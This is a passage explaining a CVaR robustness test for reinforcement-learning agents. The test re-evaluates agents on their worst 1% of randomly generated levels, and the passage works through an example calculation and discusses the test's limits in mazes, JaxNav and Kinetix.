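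The score comes from a second round of episodes on the selected levels, to correct for bad luck in the first. In a made-up example with 10 first-round episodes per level, an agent succeeds 90% of the time on 9,800 levels and 50% of the time on the other 200. The true average on the worst 1% of levels is therefore 0.50. The test would report about 0.38 from the first round alone and about 0.53 with the second round.

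A small error remains because about seven of the 100 selected levels are easy ones where the agent had bad luck in the first round. This makes the test slightly too optimistic, and running more first-round episodes would reduce the error.

This is a better test of robustness than a dozen fixed mazes. Researchers can't favour a method by choosing the levels, and each agent is tested on its own weaknesses, so a method can't do well just by avoiding the failures of its rivals. With thousands of levels, the result depends much less on any single layout. In mazes, the test separated SFL from methods that looked equally good on the hand-designed set.

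The main limitation is that the levels still come from the random generator. A layout that appears once in a million draws has only a 1% chance of being among the 10,000. Long spirals like Labyrinth are far rarer than that, so two agents could perform completely differently in such mazes and get the same CVaR score. The test measures performance on difficult, solvable levels from DR's training distribution, but provides little information about performance outside it. Hand-designed mazes, though few, remain useful for that.

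The results also depend on the generator's settings. Halving the maximum number of walls removed nearly all the differences between methods in mazes, but SFL kept a significant lead in JaxNav. Rutherford's team attributes this to how hard the robot is to steer.

The test requires a way to tell whether a level is solvable. A route search can check this for a maze, but Kinetix has no practical equivalent. Counting unsolvable levels as failures would fill the tail with them.

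CVaR is a weaker standard than the minimax regret guarantee, which covers the worst case across all levels. CVaR averages over the selected levels, so at α = 1, an agent that always fails on one of the 100 loses at most 0.01 from its score.
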